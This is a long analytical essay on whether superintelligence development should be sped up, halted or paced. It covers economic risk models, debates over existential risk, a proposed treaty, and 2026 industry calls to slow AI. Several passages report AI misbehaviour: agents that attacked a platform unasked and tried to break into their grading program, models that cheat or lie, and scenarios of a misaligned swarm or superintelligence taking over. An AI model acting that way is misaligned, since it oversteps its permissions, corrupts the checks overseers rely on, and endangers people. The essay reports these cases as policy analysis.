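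Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is greater than 1. If γ is below 1, people remain so eager to consume that the hazard rate settles at a constant level. Faster growth can then shorten humanity's expected future, because a stagnant, poor society might have lasted longer. Even with γ above 1, technology can improve too slowly to bring the hazard rate down in time. At the paper's parameter values, it has to grow faster than the fifth power of time.

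Their simulation sets γ at 1.5 and has technology grow by 2% a year. It starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They chose the other numbers so that the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall about 25 years from now. In the long run, it falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 173 years to halve. With these numbers, the simulation gives a 65% chance of survival from today onwards. This result illustrates the model and is not a forecast, since they picked today's hazard rate to match a much-cited figure.

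People in the simulation give up a growing share of their potential consumption for this safety. In the long run, potential consumption grows by 2% a year but actual consumption by only 0.8%. After a century at those rates, they would be consuming only about 30% of what they could. Governments today show little sign of such caution. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. They consider this a large underestimate of the relevant spending because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters.

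The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in a comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the theory treats policy on existential risk as a single decision by the whole world, weighing danger against consumption. In practice, countries and companies compete, and each can gain from a risk that falls on everyone. The 2024 paper still has a single planner. It accepts that bad policy could weaken or reverse its result, but argues that slowing technology reduces total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting. Competition between countries could well be such a failure.

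The same economics can support caution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) acknowledges that faster growth may bring forward the time when society is rich enough to invest heavily in safety. But standard models predict that people increasingly prefer safety to growth as they become richer, and from this the paper infers that safety deserves more weight than faster growth, other things being equal. On this reasoning, a society that is already rich should be spending on protection now.

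### Risks that speed does not shrink

Launching a superintelligence is largely a transition risk, and going faster does not automatically reduce risks of that kind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this. They extend their model by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If no one changes policy, the result depends on ζ:

- if ζ is 1, each advance carries the same danger at any speed, and speed has no effect on total risk;
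- if ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers total risk;
- if ζ is above 1, rushing makes each advance more dangerous, and faster progress raises total risk.

When all the danger comes from new technology in this way, stopping forever is the safest course, since people never take the remaining risks.

Safety spending makes the condition much easier to meet. Once people are paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. But in the simulation people pay nothing for safety until about 25 years from now, and until then ζ still has to be below 1. The paper also warns that its formula makes acceleration look safer than it is, because it assumes one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. That is true of monitoring sewage for new viruses, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

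Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) revised the paper and now put the conclusion in terms of the growth rate that minimises total risk. They find that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Up to that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces danger. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the revised paper's explanation that the risk-minimising rate can be finite when faster experimentation makes transitions more dangerous. The newsletter nevertheless tells executives that danger is something to outrun. That does not follow, because a positive risk-minimising rate rules out zero growth but does not show whether the world should speed up or slow down from its present rate.

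AI also creates state risk for as long as existing models stay in use. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that slower development spreads the same advances over more months. This lengthens exposure to existing models without changing the danger of each advance.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the last stage of AI development at full speed and puts the chance of catastrophe at 75%. Half of the cumulative hazard comes from running AI models and half from advancing to new ones. If developers took twice as long and learned nothing about safety in the extra time, the hazard from running the models would double, raising the chance of catastrophe to 87.5%. Safety research can outweigh this increase, because the paper assumes that a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. These numbers rest on assumed values.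 The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

### When one technology gets ahead of its safeguards

The results in favour of speed assume that all technologies relevant to risk speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which only the dangerous technology speeds up. Their hazard rate is A × s, where A is the level of that technology and s is a factor that shrinks as safeguards improve. They set s = 1/(1 + t)², where t is time, so safeguards improve at the same rate however fast technology advances.

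Suppose that A grows as (1 + t)^0.5. The hazard rate then falls as 1/(1 + t)^1.5, the area under its curve is 2, and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If developers speed up and A grows as (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the hazard rate still falls, but only as 1/(1 + t)^0.5. That is too slow for the area to stay finite, so humanity has no chance of surviving forever.

AI safety could resemble this case. Some safety work gets easier as AI improves, because better models can help with the research and give researchers something realistic to study. Other safeguards take calendar time, because legislators have to pass laws, inspectors need training, and some faults appear only after months of use. Binder's r represents this second kind of progress, since it lowers the launch risk each year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model has no equivalent, which is one reason its results favour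 speed so strongly.

Speeding up AI alone is also not the balanced acceleration that the theorem covers. It could become balanced if AI sped up vaccines, monitoring and government as much as weapons, but a growth model can't establish whether AI would do that. The paper suggests that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk from pandemics more than any general speedup or slowdown of technology. This is an example of differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

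### Whether the danger is temporary

The case for speed in both models depends on the danger ending at some point. Binder assumes that a successful AI ends it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how growing wealth could end it. In their simple model, if the danger never ends, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so there is no reason to hurry. Philosophers call the view that humanity is passing through a short period of unusually high danger the "time of perils" hypothesis. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea, and Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have defended versions of it.

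Many people who think existential risk is high conclude that reducing it must be enormously valuable. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, David Thorstad (2022) argues that reducing risk is usually less valuable when risk is high, because humanity would probably perish soon anyway.

If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk but none of the later risk would raise that to five. The extra century is worth having, but it is not an astronomical benefit. The gain would be the same if the risk were 1% in every century.

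Removing the present risk of extinction is worth far more if the risk will soon fall to a very low level, and the argument depends on this. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, humanity can expect about 10,000 more centuries if it survives this one. Removing the present risk is then worth about 2,000 centuries. But if the 20% risk lasts for ten centuries before it falls, making this century safe gains only about 270 centuries, because humanity would probably die out in one of the other nine.

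Thorstad thinks no one has given good reasons to expect this. According to a forum *Summary* of his later paper *High risk, low reward*, he considers Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis but objects that the 2020 model ties risk to consumption, whereas the worst dangers seem to come from technology itself. People can consume less and still be at risk from anyone who knows how to make a virus.

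Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model withstands this criticism, and danger does rise with technology in that model. But safety still comes from giving up consumption, and the assumption that β exceeds α guarantees that giving up enough will always work. That assumption would fail if a technology became so dangerous and so cheap that a few people could use it regardless of what everyone else spent on protection. Thorstad's doubt therefore still applies, though it now concerns whether people can buy safety at all.

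The EA Forum's *Time of perils* reports Shulman's more concrete reasons for hope. He expects the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters and make detection systems cheap enough to install everywhere. These changes could plausibly reduce particular dangers, but new ones could still appear, and a delay of ten or twenty years matters less if the decline takes centuries.

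### How large the other risks are

Under Binder's rule, a higher background rate means a shorter wait, but published estimates of that rate vary enormously. The firmest evidence concerns natural dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who estimated from the record of past natural catastrophes and the typical survival of other mammal species that the natural extinction rate is below one in 870,000 a year. There is no comparable historical evidence about engineered pandemics or nuclear war, so estimates of those risks rest on judgement. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure of 0.1% a year for today's total risk comes from the economist Nicholas Stern, who adopted it in his 2007 review of climate change as an assumption for discounting the future.

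Thorstad quotes two well-known estimates of the risk from all causes combined. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over roughly the coming century at one in six. Both estimates include the risk from AI, so using either as the background rate would count that risk twice.

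In *The Precipice*, Ord put the existential risk over the next century at one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, and about one in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. Most of the rest came from other or unforeseen technologies. These are his own judgements after reviewing the evidence, and he intended them only as rough orders of magnitude. They imply a risk of about 7% a century, or 0.08% a year, from everything except AI.

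In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group of experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records on ordinary forecasting questions) to estimate various risks and then try to change one another's minds. The median expert ended with a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction from AI. The median superforecaster gave 1% and about 0.4%. Subtracting the AI median from the overall median gives only a rough estimate of the extinction risk from other causes, about 0.04% a year for the experts and 0.008% for the superforecasters. Neither figure covers a permanent collapse that leaves survivors, which Ord's estimates include.

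The table applies Binder's rule to these rates, for a launch risk that starts at 50%. The last row shows a much higher rate for comparison.

| Background risk | Rate per year | Wait if launch risk falls 20% a year | Wait if it falls 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural dangers only, upper limit | 0.0001% | 51 years | 195 years |
| Superforecasters, without AI | 0.008% | 32 years | 113 years |
| Tournament experts, without AI | 0.04% | 25 years | 81 years |
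| Ord, without AI | 0.08% | 22 years | 68 years |
| Stern's assumption | 0.1% | 21 years | 64 years |
| Illustrative high rate | 1% | 11 years | 22 years |

If a launch today would carry a 50% risk, concern for humanity's survival supports waiting for decades with any of the published rates. It supports an early launch only if the risk is already low or would fall very slowly. With Stern's rate and a starting risk of 5%, for example, the best wait is still about 11 years if the risk falls by 20% a year, but there is no reason to wait if it falls by only 1% a year.

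The case for speed would also be stronger if the background rate rose. Bostrom expects existential risk from sources other than AI to grow as people develop other powerful technologies, but the table assumes constant rates. If engineered pathogens soon became easy to make, the 1% row might be the most accurate.

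## The case for stopping until safety is shown

Binder's rule depends only on whether humanity survives, so it leaves out another drawback of waiting, that a later start makes the good future shorter. Bostrom (2003) estimated this loss in *Astronomical Waste* and found it enormous but almost irrelevant beside the risk of extinction. Other arguments for a halt rely less on the distant future. Some people think that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and others object that a few companies are risking everyone's life without asking.

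### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds about 10^13 stars. An advanced civilisation might get 10^42 computing operations a second from each star, or 10^55 in total. If simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second, that is enough for 10^38 minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10^38 possible lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. Bostrom also gives an estimate for readers who doubt that simulated minds would count. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion possible lives a second.

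Extinction would lose all future lives, while a delay would lose only those that would have been lived during it. So although these numbers seem to favor the fastest possible progress, Bostrom claims that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He doesn't show the calculation, but his reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could cause would last for years or decades.

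The calculation is easy to reconstruct. Let T be the number of years for which the stars could support a civilisation, P the chance of success without a delay, and d the length of a delay that raises this chance by one percentage point. If each year of a successful future is equally valuable, the delay is worthwhile when

(P + 0.01) × (T − d) > P × T

which means when d is below 0.01 × T/(P + 0.01). If T is a billion years and success is nearly certain, the limit is about 10 million years. If the chance of success is only 50%, the limit is nearly 20 million. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay makes up for the lost time if it lowers existential risk by just one in a hundred million.

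This argument is a good answer to anyone who would hurry to settle the stars sooner. It does not show that AI development should stop for long, because the aim is to minimise existential risk from every source. If dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. Reducing AI risk by one point would then justify about ten years of delay instead of ten million. Discounting the future has a similar effect. Bostrom says his conclusion can withstand some discounting, but at a rate of only 0.1% a year, a one-point reduction again justifies about ten years of delay.

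Bostrom reaches a different conclusion for people who hold a person-affecting view. He first assumes that nobody alive in 2003 will live to see space settlement. Extinction would then deprive each of the six billion people alive that year of about 40 years of life. Bostrom compares this loss with ongoing tragedies such as poverty and disease, and concludes that reducing existential risk would be very important but would not override everything else.

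Bostrom thinks it unwise to assign less than about a 1% chance that some existing people will live long enough to share in a cosmic civilisation. If extra resources kept improving their lives, even a small chance of this could be worth an astronomical amount to them. He admits that it is uncertain whether extra resources would keep doing so, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. On these assumptions, existing people need to avoid extinction, but they also need advanced technology to arrive before they die of old age. His 2026 models express this trade-off in equations.

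A halt that never ended could itself be an existential catastrophe, because much of humanity's potential may depend on superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, but agrees that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, is more doubtful about ever building them, writing "Not now, perhaps not ever" in *Close the gates to an inhuman future* (2023).

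The objection is stronger against Aguirre's version, although people might achieve a great deal in a billion years without superintelligence. Its force against a temporary halt depends on the chance that the halt becomes permanent. If that chance were 2%, and a permanent halt meant losing the whole future, the temporary halt would have to lower the risk from AI by up to two percentage points to compensate.

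Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous futures can also produce absurd advice. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers an AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Counting instead the 10^16 people who might yet live on Earth, a figure he takes from Bostrom, raises the total to ten billion. Under some estimates that include space settlement, even a probability of 10^-30 gives trillions of expected deaths. Häggström suspects that crossing a street has a higher chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe, so taking these calculations literally would make it hard to justify even leaving home.

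Decision theorists still disagree about how to weigh tiny chances of enormous benefits, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of infinite reward should outweigh everything else. This dispute undermines the claim that a one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in risk justifies ten years of delay. It matters much less if the delay would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, because neither figure is tiny. Häggström has some sympathy for concern about future generations, but he now considers it "an impractical detour" when AI might kill people alive today.

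### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Soares, think that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. This is the central claim of their 2025 book, as quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*.

According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, an AI's behaviour comes from an automated training process rather than from code that developers write line by line. This process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights. Nobody understands the weights well enough to predict how the system will act in unfamiliar situations, so developers cannot set them by hand to give the system a particular goal.

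MIRI's *The problem* (2025) argues that even if we don't know what a superintelligence's goals would be, bad outcomes are more likely than good ones, because humans could not survive in most of the worlds it might try to create. The superintelligence might also kill people to stop them from building a rival.

Scher and colleagues share Yudkowsky's older worry that the worst faults will appear only when it is too late to correct them. They also point out that developers have not solved easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie.

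These points make a serious danger plausible but not nearly certain. Training favours behaviour that people reward, rather than picking goals at random. This can produce a system that only appears to share people's aims, but nobody has shown that it almost always will. In comments on MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, one reader complained that MIRI relies on analogies and makes no predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. Another noted that language models had turned out surprisingly willing to do what people want.

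MIRI's defenders answered that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, people could tell from watching birds that flight was possible long before anyone built an aircraft. Critics replied that someone who forecasts the climate of 2100 can also say something about 2040. The critics' argument is stronger, because the example of birds supports only the claim that superintelligence is possible, and the dispute is about what it would do.

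Other people who worry about AI give much lower estimates. Scher and colleagues quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023, and Amodei, who has put it at 10% to 25%. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor is about 70% confident that researchers already have the basic ideas they need to make AI safe, and thinks much of the remaining work is picking out the good ideas and combining them.

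Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Their proposal therefore does not depend on the claim that extinction is nearly certain, which is much harder to accept. But the comparison will not persuade someone who, like Bostrom in his 2026 paper, weighs the risk against the lives that AI could save, because nuclear power offers no benefit comparable to a cure for ageing.

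A very high starting risk changes the result of Bostrom's models. If launching today carried a 95% risk and research lowered that risk by 1% a year, the best wait in his basic model would be about 31 years. With the same rate of progress but a starting risk of 50%, it would be best to launch at once. If research lowered the risk by 20% a year, raising the starting risk from 50% to 95% would lengthen the best wait only from about seven years to ten. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism about both the danger and the progress of safety research should therefore want a long delay, even if they care only about people now alive.

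### The treaty, and when it would end

The website for the book includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which could monitor or stop them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a facility open to inspectors. Governments would also need to enforce the limits strictly, which could create other dangers.

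The treaty's limits on training are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow. The treaty would still preserve some of AI's benefits, because people could keep using existing models and the agency could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

It would also restrict research, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in five years a run of about 4 × 10^21 operations could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 today, and developers would not have to report it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why a research ban?* that if training ever became possible on ordinary home computers, the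 controls would have to be far more intrusive and would fail sooner.

Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would mean giving up some useful AI, ending the US lead in the technology and creating powers that an authoritarian government might abuse. They think the current race carries a greater risk of tyranny, since a few people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might require several years of success in alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. A single, internationally monitored project would then proceed cautiously.

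Yudkowsky and Soares think that the problem of making superintelligence safe is solvable, but that today's researchers are not up to it. *Why would making humans smarter help?* compares these researchers to alchemists, who could not tell real knowledge of how to make gold from a convincing illusion of it. Einstein, by contrast, worked out general relativity from very slight evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that biotechnology could produce researchers a step or two beyond him, who would recognise their own errors and could solve the problem given years or decades. They would design a superintelligence that they understood, instead of growing one through training.

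They do not want to rely on this plan alone. They call its prospects very uncertain and acknowledge the worry that the enhanced researchers might seize power. The plan also makes the end of the ban depend on another unproven technology. If the effort took 50 years, most people now over 40 would die before it succeeded, and Bostrom counts such deaths against delay in his models.

### Risking everyone's life without asking

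Häggström's argument does not depend on knowing the exact probability of disaster. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal as the bridge begins to lift. The driver asks a passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse.

He compares this with the decision Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, faced in August 2025 about whether to release GPT-5. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but a disaster could kill eight billion people, while the jump risked four lives, and nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability of such a disaster. The driver had also asked his passengers for permission. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty to hold back. Earlier releases that did not end in disaster do not refute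 his argument about "the leading AI companies' choice to push full speed ahead", just as a successful jump would not have made the driver's gamble reasonable.

Since no activity is free of risk, Häggström has to allow some chance of disaster. He uses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for continued AI development. Aaronson's own figure is 2%, partly because he hopes AI will protect people from other dangers. Häggström says only that his own is far below the present risk, which he puts at more than 10%.

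He also warns against applying such a limit separately to every new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be slightly less than half. A limit on acceptable risk therefore has to cover the whole course of development, including rival companies' releases.

In medicine, exposing a patient to a serious risk usually requires informed consent. Häggström admits that this rule is hard to apply to technologies that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, but without vetoes, some people would face risks they had refused. He therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Even then, voters in the United States, where the leading companies are based, could not consent on behalf of the rest of the world.

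Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that imposing a risk on others without asking cannot be wrong in itself, since anyone who drives to work might run somebody over and anyone who talks to a friend might pass on the flu. He concludes that the argument has to depend on the numbers. Häggström could accept this, since he already allows very small risks. Traffic also differs from AI development in that legislatures set its rules and most people who bear the risk also benefit from driving.

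A harder reply is that nobody consented to the status quo either. Someone who dies of cancer during a ten-year ban, when AI might have found a cure, never agreed to the ban and could have blocked it if everyone had a veto. One answer is that a halt leaves people with dangers they already face, while a launch adds a new one. Voters can also reverse a halt, but not an extinction. These are good reasons to demand more from those who want to launch than from those who want to wait, but delay is still not neutral for the people who die during it.

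### The Statement on Superintelligence and what people want

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, combined the demands for safety and consent in a single sentence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both

1. broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably;
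2. strong public buy-in.

More than 71,000 people have signed, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

The Statement does not define "broad" or "strong", or name anyone to judge whether the conditions hold. This vagueness helps explain how people with such different politics could sign it, but it also means they may disagree about when the ban should end. The conditions are minimum requirements, so meeting both would not automatically lift the ban.

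Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, asked how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it, the Marketing AI Institute reports. Scientists can gather evidence from weaker systems, but Yudkowsky argues that good behaviour in a weak system is a poor guide to a strong one. If he is right, some risk will remain however long the research continues, including in the monitored project that Scher and colleagues envisage. "Until safety is shown" must then mean until the remaining risk falls to a level that someone has to choose.

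The Future of Life Institute released a national US poll along with the Statement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% supported the present unregulated development. The announcement does not give the poll's question wording, sample size or dates. The institute was also campaigning for the policy that the poll results supported.

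Its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The published percentages do not support this. Someone can reject unregulated development and still want rapid progress under better rules, and others may have had no opinion. The 64% figure is more relevant to a halt, and suggests considerable support for the Statement's first condition. It does not measure whether people would still want a ban if it lasted 30 years or delayed cures for their own illnesses.

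Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers at leading conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents therefore put the chance below 10%, far from Yudkowsky and Soares's view. The survey also predates the models of the past three years. Respondents were asked how likely disaster was, so a researcher who answered 10% might want to stop at once or might, like some of Bostrom's readers, consider the gamble worth taking.

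## The case for controlled development

People who want neither an early launch nor a worldwide ban can still influence how AI arrives. They can try to get protective technologies into use before the dangers they guard against, and they can limit how fast the most capable systems improve. Since at least 2002, researchers have discussed the order in which technologies arrive. Limits on speed became a central topic in the summer of 2026, when employees and heads of the leading AI companies began to ask for them.

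### Protection before danger

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He doubted that anyone could permanently block a feasible and profitable technology, but thought that people could influence when it arrived. He therefore argued that they should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. For nanotechnology, he wanted defensive systems in place before many independent powers could attack, and for biology, he wanted vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors to stay ahead of new biological weapons.

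Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues developed the idea into a principle for research policy in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself less dangerous, from defensive technologies, which limit the harm it does, and substitutes, which provide a similar benefit at lower risk. Low-emission energy is their example of a technology that governments already favour for this reason.

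Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called his version "d/acc", for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration, in the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He worried that a central authority with the power to choose safe technologies might abuse it, so he favoured defences that people can use without such an authority, including cleaner indoor air and more secure software. In a 2025 follow-up he also discussed being able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, in case AI needed to be slowed in an emergency.

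More recent proposals apply the same thinking to AI tools. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends early work on AI for forecasting, detecting new pathogens, and helping rivals negotiate and keep agreements. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a similar list for the US government. Its *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for faster development of technologies that help society withstand AI-driven disruption, and of ways to verify agreements between parties that distrust each other.

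A network that looks for new viruses in sewage shows why the order matters. Suppose that infections in a city of ten million double every four days. Doctors might notice the outbreak once 100,000 people have caught the virus, while the network could detect it at 1,000. Growing from 1,000 to 100,000 infections takes between six and seven doublings, so the network would give about 27 days of extra warning. But the network takes years to build, so it has to be in place before the virus starts spreading.

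Suppose also that the network will be ready in four years, and that in three years AI will make such viruses much easier to engineer. From then on, the yearly risk of a catastrophic outbreak is 2% without the network and 0.5% with it. (These numbers are invented.) The world therefore faces a 2% risk in the fourth year. Finishing the network a year early would lower that to 0.5% without delaying AI. Holding back the dangerous capability for a year would avoid the whole 2%, but people would have to wait for any good it could do. If builders stopped work on the network during the delay, the same unprotected year would come later.

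Sewage sensors are of little use to an attacker, but a model that is better at vaccine research may also be better at designing viruses, so a company cannot speed up only the protective use. It can give defenders access first, and governments can pay for the vaccine factories and technicians that defenders need. That head start ends when a rival catches up or someone steals the model. Differential development is therefore easiest to justify for equipment and institutions, and hardest for advances in general models. A government that wants more time may have to slow those advances.

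### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, counted 1,224 signatures when he reproduced most of its text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories say society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development.

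The letter does not yet ask anyone to slow down, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Some signatories wanted more than the text requests. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming burst of AI progress to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that companies must coordinate to slow the race, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said more tentatively that companies "may have to pace" development to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities.

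In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan observe that the letter assumes companies are close to automating AI research and that doing so would be dangerous. They find evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but think it less clear how much automation would speed up AI or how severe the risks would be. They recommend preparing to slow down without committing to it.

In September Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, went further and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had tried to break into the program that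 graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
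3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators would have desks, passes and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable conclusions. For the second step, the US government would have to exempt competitors from antitrust law so that they could discuss limits. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels for the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

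Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, and he compares studying their faults to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models give researchers much better evidence. He believes spending "an extra year or two" on alignment before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

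The benefit of a two-year delay depends on how fast safety research progresses. In Bostrom's example, the risk falls by 20% a year, so two extra years lower it from 50% to 32%. To halve the risk in that time, research would have to remove about 29% of the remaining risk each year. Someone who expects much slower progress would need either a longer delay or a different plan.

### From proposal to legislation

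The plan's limits between countries would be hard to verify. Amodei compares a possible "speed limit" on self-improvement to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. The evaluators inside companies could help, but only in countries that let them in.

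By late November, Amodei (2026) had turned to what a single government could require by law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it, use it internally or release it. Government bodies or approved outsiders would test the models, and the authorities could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. The other principles are permanent evaluators, a waiting period, and safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities.

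During the waiting period, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version that still allows safety and security research. Even a 90-day wait would delay each generation by at most 90 days, because researchers could keep working with older models. A full year's delay would require applying the rule to at least four generations.

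Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants democracies to build advanced AI before authoritarian states do, values its benefits and thinks developers can make it safe. Only the first reason would disappear if every country paused together. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz therefore asks him to say whether he would support a pause that everyone joined. Mowshowitz likes much of the plan but doubts that risk reports and audits will have any force, since a company could comply only on paper. He adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given the evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

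Others object to the source of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he does not want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its head asked for slower development. This is a good objection to limits that companies negotiate among themselves, but it is weaker against the November proposal, which would let public authorities stop companies' training runs, including Anthropic's.

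Representative Greg Casar thinks even those powers would not be enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### Four ways to set the pace

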